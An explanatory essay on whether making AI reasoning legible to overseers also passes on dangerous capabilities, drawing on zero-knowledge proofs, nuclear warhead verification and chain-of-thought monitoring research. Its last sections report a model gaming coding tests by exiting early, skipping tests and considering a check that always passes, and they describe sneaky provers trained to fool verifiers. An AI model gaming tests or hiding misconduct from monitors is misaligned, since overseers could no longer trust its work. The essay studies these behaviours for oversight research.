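# Does explaining a model's reasoning to overseers also hand over its capabilities?

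## The question and the argument behind it

AI models now do some kinds of work better than the people who have to check it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem known as scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. An obvious remedy is to have the model show its reasoning in a form the checker can follow. But an explanation clear enough to check may also be clear enough to learn from, and developers and governments want to keep many people from gaining some of these models' abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. How far oversight conflicts with restricting these abilities depends on how much of the ability people acquire when they check the reasoning.

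A case from computer security illustrates both sides of the question. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. The model first tried fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random input to see what breaks it, and then tried analysing the code directly. Neither worked. It then searched the project's commit history, the log of changes its programmers had made, and found a security-related change. It looked for other places where the program called the same function, in case the fix had missed one, and produced a file that crashes GhostScript.

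A reviewer can confirm the flaw by opening the crash file and watching the program fail. The explanation adds the reason for the failure, which helps whoever writes the fix. It also describes a method, which is to read old security fixes and look for places they didn't cover. The method isn't specific to GhostScript. An experienced security researcher already knows it and learns only about this bug, but a novice might learn how to find more. Reviewers also won't always have a crash file. Carlini and colleagues looked for memory corruption partly because it shows up as crashes, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. To confirm a logic error, a reviewer would rely much more on the model's argument.

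Security engineers have faced a version of this problem for years. When a vendor publishes a patch, attackers can study it and attack machines that have not yet installed it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) says the patch "provides a roadmap to the bug".

### Overseers and what they read

An overseer is a person or model that checks another model's work or conduct and is usually less capable than that model. Examples include the GhostScript reviewer and a small model that reads everything a large one writes and flags what looks wrong.

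The overseer may read the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The trace includes false starts, such as Claude's fruitless fuzzing. The overseer may instead get a reasoning summary, a shortened account that developers show to users in place of the full trace. Many commercial models come with only the summary. For GhostScript, the summary would only need one sentence saying that an earlier fix had left a similar call unrepaired.

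Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, shapes much of the form of reasoning traces. A model practising mathematics is rewarded when the final number is right, whether or not anyone could follow the steps before it. Developers therefore cannot assume that traces will be legible. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning, so a page of algebra may be legible to a mathematician but not to a nurse. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, complain that researchers have used the word inconsistently, some to mean that a human can read the text and others to mean that a weak checker can reject the bad answers.

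Part of the confusion arises because overseers have two different jobs. One is checking that an answer is right. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines this job formally. A stronger model, the prover, proposes solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, accepts or rejects them. The arrangement is complete if the prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. It is sound if the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same class could write, including a prover trying to fool it. Real models only approximate these properties. Neither property depends on how the prover reached its solution, so a tidy proof written afterwards works just as well.

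The other job is checking that the model is not misbehaving. For example, an overseer may need to check that a coding agent told to make a test pass fixed the program rather than tampering with the test. An explanation written afterwards is of little use here, because a model that cheated could leave the cheating out. The overseer needs the trace, which is the text the model wrote as it worked. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misconduct by reading the trace. If the agent's trace contains a plan to edit the test file and the overseer spots it, monitorability was good in that instance.

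*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect traces to reveal misconduct. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write out intermediate steps, because today's standard architecture can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must write something out and read it back. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't have to. The paper also warns that a trace may still be incomplete and may leave out the incriminating part.

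Confirming a hard result and catching a cheat also expose different material. An overseer may need every step of the argument, in cleaned-up form, to confirm the result. The evidence of cheating may be only three lines of the trace, but somebody has to find them, which means handing over the whole trace, including any technique it contains.

### What a recipient can gain

People mean different things when they say that an explanation "gives away a capability." One meaning is that the recipient gets an answer they can use without needing to understand it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked that model, a successor to Opus 4.6, to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight. The next morning they had a complete, working exploit (a program that turns a flaw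 into an attack).

Capability transfer is a gain in what the recipient can do on new problems, and it lasts after the explanation is gone. This is a larger gain than getting help through one problem. A novice who follows a model's instructions line by line can finish a job he couldn't have done alone, yet be no better at the next one. Capability has transferred if someone reads the GhostScript account and, a month later, finds an unrelated vulnerability in another program without a model's help.

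For people, much of the measurement concerns uplift, the gain in what a person can accomplish with an AI's help over what they could do with ordinary resources. If a student with a search engine completes one step of a laboratory protocol and a similar student with a chatbot completes three, the difference is uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express it as a ratio for harmful tasks,

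$$U = \frac{\text{performance of person with AI}}{\text{performance of person alone}},$$

where the person alone still has web search and the other usual tools. A value of 1 means the AI added nothing. If the person alone could not do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio runs off to infinity, which they treat as a warning flag that the model has turned an incapable actor into a capable one. They also want a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything beyond passing on the model's output.

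Uplift in this sense doesn't measure learning, because the person still has the AI at hand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the term. Some organisations mean any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful use by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to improvement from one model version to the next. The paper also cautions that higher scores with AI don't necessarily mean that human capability has risen, since the AI can change what the task tests.

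When the recipient is a model, it usually learns through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs to acquire some of the teacher's abilities. A developer might distil its largest model into one that fits on a phone. A competitor might distil that model without permission, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls adversarial distillation. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, worries above all that the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

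Another measure, transfer utility, has a misleading name. It is how often a weaker model reaches the right answer when given part of a stronger model's trace. Roytburg and colleagues show the weaker model the opening portion of a trace, let it continue from there, and average its success over portions ranging from the first few per cent to the whole. If a small model solves a geometry problem after seeing the first third of a large model's working, that raises the trace's score. But the small model is not trained on the trace, which only helps it with that one problem. Only a separate experiment can show whether a trace with high transfer utility also makes good training material.

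### The argument

Non-proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, is the aim of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. In a recent example, Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Transparency here means showing a model's reasoning to those who check it. Developers say they want both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans, which include blocking bad actors from dangerous capabilities and overseeing a system as well as if a human understood all its reasons for an output.

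The case for thinking that these aims collide runs as follows.

1. Overseers weaker than the model need its reasoning in a form they can follow.
2. Reasoning that lets a weaker reader check also lets a weaker reader or model do more.
3. The text reaches actors whom the developer, or the state, wants to keep from having the capability.

Therefore transparency and non-proliferation conflict.

The argument works only if "do more" means the same thing throughout. If readers merely become able to repeat one answer, and the capability that needs guarding is the skill of finding such answers, the conclusion does not follow. The word "conflict" also needs care. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine a related argument, that an AI which reliably pursues its users' goals is less likely to go out of control but more useful to people who want to cause harm. They conclude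 that the extent of the trade-off between these two risks depends on circumstances and needs empirical study, and that nobody can prove the dilemma from concepts alone. Their conclusion also fits the argument here, because each premise can hold for one task and fail for another.

The premise that overseers need readable reasoning is plausible in general, because Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability widens. But it fails wherever an overseer can confirm an answer by other means, as with the crash file for GhostScript. Cryptographers have also long had proofs that convince a checker that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Theory bears on how far such methods reach, as do experiments that give weak overseers an answer alone, a summary or a full trace and count their mistakes. For misconduct, the relevant comparison is between overseers who see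 only what a model did and overseers who also see what it wrote beforehand.

The argument depends mostly on the link between checking reasoning and being able to do it. One measure of good reasoning nearly includes that link in its definition. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a trace for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the steps that a reader with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output. Its examples of a top score are "a complete mathematical proof or a step-by-step tutorial". A tutorial is a very clear case of handing over know-how, though full coverage guarantees only that the reader can reach this output, not that they can solve the next problem.

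For human readers, then, the premise falls if people can follow reasoning without becoming able to produce it, in the way that one can follow a chess commentary for years and still lose. The telling evidence is a test on new problems after the explanation has gone. For models there is a different escape. Antidistillation is altering a model's visible reasoning so that it stays useful to readers but trains students poorly, a goal that *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes in much the same terms. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, state it as an optimisation problem: among all ways $\mathcal{T}$ of rewriting a trace $r$, find the one that minimises the student's later performance, subject to

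$$\mathrm{Sim}(r, \mathcal{T}(r)) > \tau,$$

so that the rewritten trace stays close enough to the original for a human reader. One of their devices is to put each conclusion before its justification. People read mathematics that way all the time, with the lemma first and the proof after, but a student model that imitates the order has to state a result before it has worked it out. If rewriting of this kind succeeds, the premise is false for students and untouched for people. Ding and colleagues in fact list learning from the model among the benefits that visible traces bring to users, and it is the very thing non-proliferation would prevent when the subject is dangerous. Experiments that train students on original and altered reasoning can decide the matter for models. They need a comparison with students that train on answers alone, or the reasoning will get credit for what the answers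 taught.

The argument also depends on who reads the text. A developer can give the full trace to an internal monitor or a vetted auditor while showing users only a summary. Korbak and colleagues strongly advocate monitoring but decline to recommend showing traces to users, because publicity might push developers to train the traces to look harmless. The premise also matters little if the unwanted readers already have the capability, or could build it themselves by reinforcement learning. However, users can sometimes extract hidden reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum describes prompts that get a model to write out its reasoning, or to criticise someone else's reasoning in revealing detail. We can look at the record of deployed models to see how often these prompts work.

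Restricting access also shuts out people who could check the claims. When Carlini and colleagues wrote about Mythos Preview, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Outsiders can check very little for now, but Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld documents so that outsiders can later confirm the documents existed at the time.

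### Commercial advantage and dangerous skill

"Capability" can mean something a company wants to keep from its competitors or something nobody wants a criminal to have. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the exposure of proprietary advantages and the risk of misuse as separate arguments against open traces. They need separate treatment because a trace can raise one concern without the other. For example, an elegant solution to an olympiad problem is useful to a rival laboratory but endangers no one, while a trace that corrects a mistake in a nerve agent recipe should stay secret even though it has no commercial value.

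The two risks also call for different remedies. Distillation requires many outputs, so a developer can let an auditor, or even the public, read a modest number of traces without giving a competitor much to train on. But a single reading of a dangerous recipe may be enough to pass it on. A company that hides every trace to protect its lead therefore can't justify the whole policy as a way to prevent proliferation. Critics who expose the commercial motive still haven't shown that the dangerous traces should be open.

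In some fields the two kinds of capability are hard to separate. Coding skill is among the most valuable capabilities a rival could distil, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that the student model may keep that skill while learning little of the teacher's safety training. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

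## What theory says about proving without teaching

Take the claim that 8051 is not a prime number. One way to back it is to give two factors, 83 and 97, which anyone can multiply to get 8051. A reader who does so has no reason left to doubt the claim, but is no better at factoring the next number. Another way is to point out that 8051 = 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always splits into factors, because

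$$a^2 - b^2 = (a-b)(a+b),$$

and here the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. This remark teaches a method. Take the first square above the number, subtract the number, and see whether the remainder is itself a square. If it isn't, try the next square up. A reader who has followed this can go on to split 9991, which is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103. The method is quick only when the two factors lie close together, but the reader couldn't do it before.

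Both explanations prove the claim, so an overseer who only wants to know whether 8051 is prime could accept the factors without hearing about the squares. She doesn't need the factors either. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8051 were prime, dividing 2^8050 by 8051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2274, so 8051 is not prime, and she can do this calculation without learning the factors.

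So at least in arithmetic, someone can be certain of a result without gaining any skill. Cryptographers have worked out how far this extends.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Ordinary proofs usually reveal more than the fact they establish. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, give the example of proving that a tour of a network can visit every point exactly once. The obvious proof is to show the tour, which also gives the reader the route. They also mention a method for proving that a number has exactly two distinct prime divisors without revealing them. If the number were too long for any computer to factor, the checker would be convinced that the two primes exist but unable to name either.

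Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier could have computed for itself everything it saw, given only that the claim is true. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, express this through a program called a simulator. Without interacting with the prover, the simulator produces records of conversations that no reasonably fast test can tell from real ones. If such a program exists, the verifier could have run it itself. Anything the verifier can work out after the real conversation it could also have worked out without it, so it can't have learned a method from the conversation.

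In their main example, the prover claims that she can colour the points in a network of points and lines with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Such a colouring can be very hard to find in a large network, but anyone can check it. She convinces the verifier of her claim without showing him the colouring, as follows.

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that, say, every red point becomes blue, every blue point green and every green point red. She puts each point's colour in its own locked box and hands over the boxes without the keys.
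2. The verifier picks one line at random.
3. The prover gives him the keys to the two boxes at its ends.
4. He opens them. If the colours match, or a key doesn't fit, he rejects the claim. If the colours differ, the two of them start again with a fresh shuffle.

If no proper colouring exists, then however the prover fills the boxes, at least one line will expose her. In a network with $m$ lines the verifier picks such a line with a probability of at least $1/m$ in each round. With 100 lines, a cheat survives 1,000 rounds with a probability of at most

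$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

Goldreich and colleagues have the two parties play $m^2$ rounds, which would be 10,000 here, and then the chance falls below $e^{-100}$.

In each round the verifier sees two different colours chosen at random. He can't assemble the colouring from many rounds, because each shuffle changes what the colours stand for. The simulator guesses which line the verifier will choose, puts two different colours at its ends and arbitrary contents in the other boxes, and discards the round if the guess was wrong. After roughly $m$ tries for each round, it has a record that looks genuine, although it never had a colouring. The record can't convince anyone else, because the verifier could have forged it in the same way. An inspector who had sat through all the rounds would be sure of the claim but couldn't convince the public by publishing his notes.

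On a computer, encryption replaces the boxes, so the result assumes that secure encryption exists. Computer scientists can translate any claim that has a short, quickly checkable proof into a question about three-colouring, so anyone who holds such a proof can convince others of the claim without revealing the proof.

The definition must also hold for a verifier who breaks the rules to trick the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a protocol that fails this test. The prover must show that a number is not a square in modular arithmetic, where only remainders count. The verifier sends her a series of disguised numbers, some squares and some not, and she sorts them. An honest verifier built each one himself, so her answers only repeat what he knew. A dishonest one can include 42 without knowing whether it is a square, and learn this from her answer. Goldreich and colleagues repair a similar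 protocol by making the verifier first show that he already knows the answer to his question. Overseers who question an AI model freely don't have to show this, so they can learn more as it answers more of their questions.

### Google's hidden circuit

In March 2026, researchers at Google and elsewhere used a zero-knowledge proof to keep a method of attack from spreading. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures web traffic and most cryptocurrencies. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that the attack would take minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of such a computer. This was nearly a twentyfold reduction from earlier estimates. They wanted defenders to know how near the threat was but withheld the circuit,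 the sequence of operations that makes the attack so efficient.

Babbush and colleagues proved that they have a circuit of at most a stated size that correctly adds two points on a particular elliptic curve for 9,024 test inputs. This is much narrower than a claim that they can break the cryptography. A public program took the secret circuit as its private input, ran the tests and counted the operations. Special software then produced a proof that the program had run as written. The program derives the test inputs from the circuit, which keeps the researchers from choosing easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs would pass every test with a probability of at most $0.99^{9024}$, or about $2^{-130}$. The step from point addition to the complete attack, which performs 28 such additions, rests on ordinary published reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the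 claim reveals two features of their design, which they consider unsurprising.

The security company Trail of Bits reports in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that bugs in the checking program let it pass off a false proof as genuine. Google has since fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims are unaffected. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs still require trust, but move it from scientific experts to compilers, programming languages and cryptographers.

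The secret lasted about two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, read the Google team's earlier papers and built circuits that needed similar resources and were slightly better on one measure. Gidney, who co-authored the Google paper, had expected something like this. He gives three reasons why such secrecy tends to fail. Announcing a solution but withholding it draws people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it, since the hard part is often knowing that the problem is worth the work. The announcement also identifies targets for anyone willing to use force. He now thinks researchers should publish such results openly.

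None of this contradicts the theory. The definition of zero knowledge compares the verifier with someone who has heard from a trusted source that the claim is true, so it doesn't count the truth of the claim as a leak. With a dangerous capability, though, knowing that somebody has achieved it, and with what resources, may be a good part of the help a rival needs. The case is weaker evidence about whether the proof itself leaks anything, because Schrottenloher got the key ideas from papers that the team had published openly beforehand. A stricter policy might have held those papers back.

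### Inspecting nuclear warheads

Arms control has struggled with the same conflict for longer, and both sides of it appear in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to help other states acquire them. Article VI commits every party to pursue disarmament, which the others will want to verify. But an inspector who looked inside a warhead to confirm that it was real might learn something about building one. In *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two countries conclude that unrestricted access to warheads would breach the treaty, and that inspectors also have a duty not to gain information that would help proliferation.

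Since 2007 the two countries have been developing an instrument called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compares the reading with what the host has declared. The inspector sees only a green or red light, and the unit then deletes the data. For the first field test, in June 2009, the countries swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and a cobalt-60 source replaced the warhead's core. A later version checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold, because the exact composition may be secret. The team tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved its accuracy and tested it against standard samples in 2014.

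The inspector has to trust the light without seeing the measurement behind it. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore designed the instrument jointly and built it from standard parts. The inspector can ask the host to replace any part before use, and the inspector's side can then check the replaced part for alterations. The inspector also has to know something about the site. In December 2010 the countries held an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time in their real roles. The British hosts withheld the building plans and declined to discuss how the containers were built. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors couldn't identify routes by which someone might divert material, couldn't judge how well the seals would work, and doubted whether the host could be stopped from fooling the detector.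 The two governments recommend asking why each piece of information is secret. Details of a site's physical protection, for example, are sensitive but clearly different from a warhead design.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without measuring the secret in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In a companion article, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, they argue that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder to certify. Their protocol compares each inspected item with a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine, perhaps because he picked it himself from a deployed missile.

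The comparison uses a beam of neutrons and detectors in which neutrons leave countable bubbles. Suppose a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in front of it, and 600 at one spot behind the reference warhead. The host privately preloads that detector with 400 bubbles. If the inspected item matches the reference, the total is 1,000 there and at every other spot, so the inspector sees a uniform result that he could have predicted. A fake that lets through enough neutrons to leave 700 bubbles gives a total of 1,100. The inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the items, including the reference, so that the host can't prepare false preloads to suit the fakes.

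In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a version of this with aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. An identical arrangement of cubes gave the flat picture, and its random scatter was close to what theory predicts when the picture carries no information. They then tried four altered arrangements. Swapping left and right, adding a steel cube and removing one all showed up clearly. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium showed up less clearly (p = 0.013), and they suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small.

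They also work out how often a host might get away with cheating. Suppose that he presents nine fakes alongside the one reference item, with nine false preloads to match. There is one chance in ten that the inspector happens to pair every item with its own preload. Otherwise at least one item meets the wrong preload, and if such a mismatch slips through a tenth of the time, the host escapes with a probability of

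$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.19.$$

The parties can lower this figure as far as they like by repeating the inspection. The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, and the protocol assumes that inspectors follow the rules while the host watches. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment with a different neutron technique, in which inspectors learn at most an upper limit on an object's mass and isotopes. A thick enough filter can make that limit too loose to be useful.

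### How much carries over to AI oversight

The warhead protocol depends on a reference item and a question both sides can state exactly, in this case whether two objects are the same. Overseers of AI models seldom have a reference for a new piece of work, and many of their questions are vague. The claim that a file crashes GhostScript is exact enough to prove, but the claim that a program does what the customer wanted is not, because nobody has written down everything the customer wanted.

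Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, try to extend interactive proofs to claims of this looser kind. A weak but trusted model learns from labelled examples how to question a stronger model that it can't trust. They also ask whether the strong model can keep the verifier from learning more than the answer, and mention the copying of models as a practical reason to want this. They add two players to the training, a second verifier that tries to draw extra information out of the conversation and a simulator that tries to imitate the conversation without taking part. The strong model scores better when the imitation is good. They measured leakage on a toy problem, deciding whether two networks of about ten points have the same structure, and found that it tended to fall as they gave the imitation more weight in training. This problem is much simpler than hiding how a capable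 model writes software, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

When people can state a claim exactly, proof-checking software already lets them accept reasoning they don't understand. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail that a small program can check every step. An overseer reads the theorem and its definitions, then runs the checker. The theorem would be just as certain if the proof ran to a hundred thousand lines that no human could follow. The same method works for software whose required behaviour someone has written down formally. In these cases the first premise of the argument for a conflict doesn't hold, because the overseer doesn't need readable reasoning.

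The overseer still has to check that the theorem covers everything the program should do. Suppose a model proves that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. To find such gaps, the overseer has to understand the task, but not the proof.

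Publishing a machine-checked proof also exposes the ideas in it. The overseer doesn't need to study the file, but anyone else can take a useful intermediate result from it or train a student model on it. A developer could avoid this by letting a trusted outsider run the checker in private and announce whether the proof passes. In principle, even the outsider is unnecessary. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) shows how someone can demonstrate that they know a proof in a given logical system without revealing any of it. With software like the Google team's, the proof file would be the private input and the checker would be the public program. Such software must account for every step the computer takes, which Trail of Bits describe as demanding even for ordinary programs.

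These methods offer much less help with the overseer's other job, catching misconduct. A coding agent could copy the customer's data elsewhere while it worked and still deliver a program with a flawless proof. The proof covers only the program, not the agent's conduct or its reasons. A developer could perhaps prove in zero knowledge that a particular monitoring program had read the hidden trace and flagged nothing, since that is an exact claim about a computation. But the assurance would be only as good as the monitor, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the incriminating part may be missing from the trace.

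Oversight of AI also differs from arms control because people usually ask a model for something they want to use, whereas an arms inspector checks a warhead without taking it away. A bank whose software has a flaw gains little from a proof that a repair exists. Trail of Bits argues more generally that a zero-knowledge proof of a security flaw can persuade people that a patch is urgent, but that defenders also rely on the technical details, which someone eventually has to disclose.

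The user often needs only the answer, though. The bank can install a repair without learning how the model found the flaw, just as someone who needs the factors of 8051 can use 83 and 97 and ignore the squares used to find them. But multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the factors, and a repair has no equally simple check. The bank can run tests, and if those are inconclusive, its engineers will want the model to explain.

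## Experiments on what weaker overseers need to see

An explanation helps the bank's engineers only if they can follow it, and training a model for correct answers alone can make its explanations very hard to follow. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People checking the solutions under a time limit became slower and made more mistakes. They struggled most with problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

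### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues tried a remedy called the prover-verifier game, in which training goes in rounds. In the main run, the verifier, the weaker model that judges the solutions, had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

1. The researchers train a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
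2. They give the prover other problems and tell it, at random, to be helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. The sneaky prover should write an incorrect one that convinces it.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the prover for succeeding in its role.
4. The prover's latest solutions join the pool from which the next verifier learns, including the ones that fooled the last verifier.

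The reward depends on $V$, the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for the prover's attempts at the same problem:

$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and the solution does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A helpful prover that gets the right answer but explains it less convincingly than usual therefore loses a point. Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the game, in which the provers respond perfectly to whatever the verifier does. They prove that this version has a stable outcome exactly when the proofs can be complete and sound, but the result is not guaranteed to hold for real models.

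The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one problem, two friends split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. The sneaky solution sets out every step clearly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the friends buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

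To test whether solutions written for a small model also suit people, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They left out four people who did no better than chance. From round to round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people found its solutions as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems. In a smaller pilot, ten people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. The pilot is weaker evidence because these people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their judgements.

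The trial shows that the form of an explanation matters a great deal to people who rely on one, but not that they need one, because no group saw only the final answers and most adults can solve grade-school problems themselves. The game also requires problems with known answers, whereas overseers most need help with problems nobody knows the answer to. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write legibly on the first kind of problem will also write legibly on the second, but they didn't test this.

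The size of the verifier mattered too. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense, such as a solution to a problem about a family's ages that ended with somebody paying 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover also failed, because it didn't get harder to fool and the solutions stayed hard to read. Poor tuning may explain both failures, but the researchers suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work. If so, some models may be so far ahead of their overseers that rewriting the explanation won't help.

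### Leaving the explanation to a second model

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover got 60 per cent of problems right, against 80 per cent for the other model. They attribute the gap largely to giving one model two jobs, and they follow a suggestion from the 2024 paper to separate them. They train a solver only to get answers right. A second model, the honest translator, rewrites the finished solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one. The honest translator loses reward if it makes one of the solver's wrong answers convincing.

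Kim and Lee tested small open models on 1,024 new problems. The solver got 57.0 per cent right, and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3 per cent, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy the ordinary game loses. That model had to write its proof without working anything out beforehand, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have hurt its score. They observe that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they had no human checkers, and nobody has shown that people can check the translations more accurately.

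Neither paper measured what a student could learn from the checkable text. The 2024 experiment was a natural place to do so, because the prover was instructed to act as a tutor and maximise the user's understanding. Kirchner and colleagues limited each person to four hours' work, partly because learning along the way would have made the provers harder to compare. They did not test people on new problems before and after, or train another model on the solutions.

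The translator still changes what a developer might have to reveal. An overseer checking an answer can use the translated text instead of the trace, and the translator's reward doesn't require the text to include the method behind the answer unless the verifier won't accept the answer without it. In grade-school mathematics the method is usually needed, because checking an answer about gallons of paint means going through the steps that produce it. So the first premise holds for this kind of work, though the overseer needs a readable argument, which may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer.

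### Watching what a model does

OpenAI has tested what a model's reasoning trace adds to a record of its actions when an overseer is checking for misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI monitored a model for cheating while training it. The model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, had to write code that passed a set of tests. It found two ways to cheat on almost every exercise: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the testing software skip tests.

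The researchers used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as the monitor. They gave one copy only the monitored model's actions and outputs, and gave another copy the trace as well. Both cheats leave telltale words in the code, so the researchers could search for those words afterwards and count how many cheats each copy had caught.

| Cheat | Caught from actions and outputs | Caught with the trace as well |
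|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both cheats together | 60% | 95% |

The monitor with the trace did better without simply flagging everything. Of the runs it flagged, 77 per cent contained one of these two cheats, compared with 81 per cent for the other monitor, and some of the remaining runs may have contained other cheats. The even weaker GPT-4o-mini also caught a fair amount of the cheating. The figures cover only two simple cheats, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have cheated in ways neither they nor the monitor noticed.

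OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) extended the comparison to 24 test environments. In some tests, the monitor must judge whether a planted hint influenced the answer. In others, it must identify which steps the model took, or whether the model's output has some property, such as a hidden shortcut in the code. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. The main exception was a test of whether models change their answers to please the user, where even the trace revealed little. Longer traces generally helped, and monitors gained more from extra thinking time when they could read the trace.

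The researchers also questioned the model afterwards about its conduct, asking, for example, whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors learned much more when they could read the new reasoning these questions prompted than when they saw only the model's reply. So a translator's account probably couldn't replace the trace when the overseer suspects misconduct.

### How much detail reveals intent

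In one case that GPT-4o flagged, the model noted in its reasoning that the tests examined only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard. It considered a "fudge" that would make a checking function always report success. An overseer reading this needs to know that a check that always succeeds is worthless, but not how to write a working one. The trace wouldn't teach her how, because the model avoided the problem. To confirm that an honest solution was right, she would have had to follow the code.

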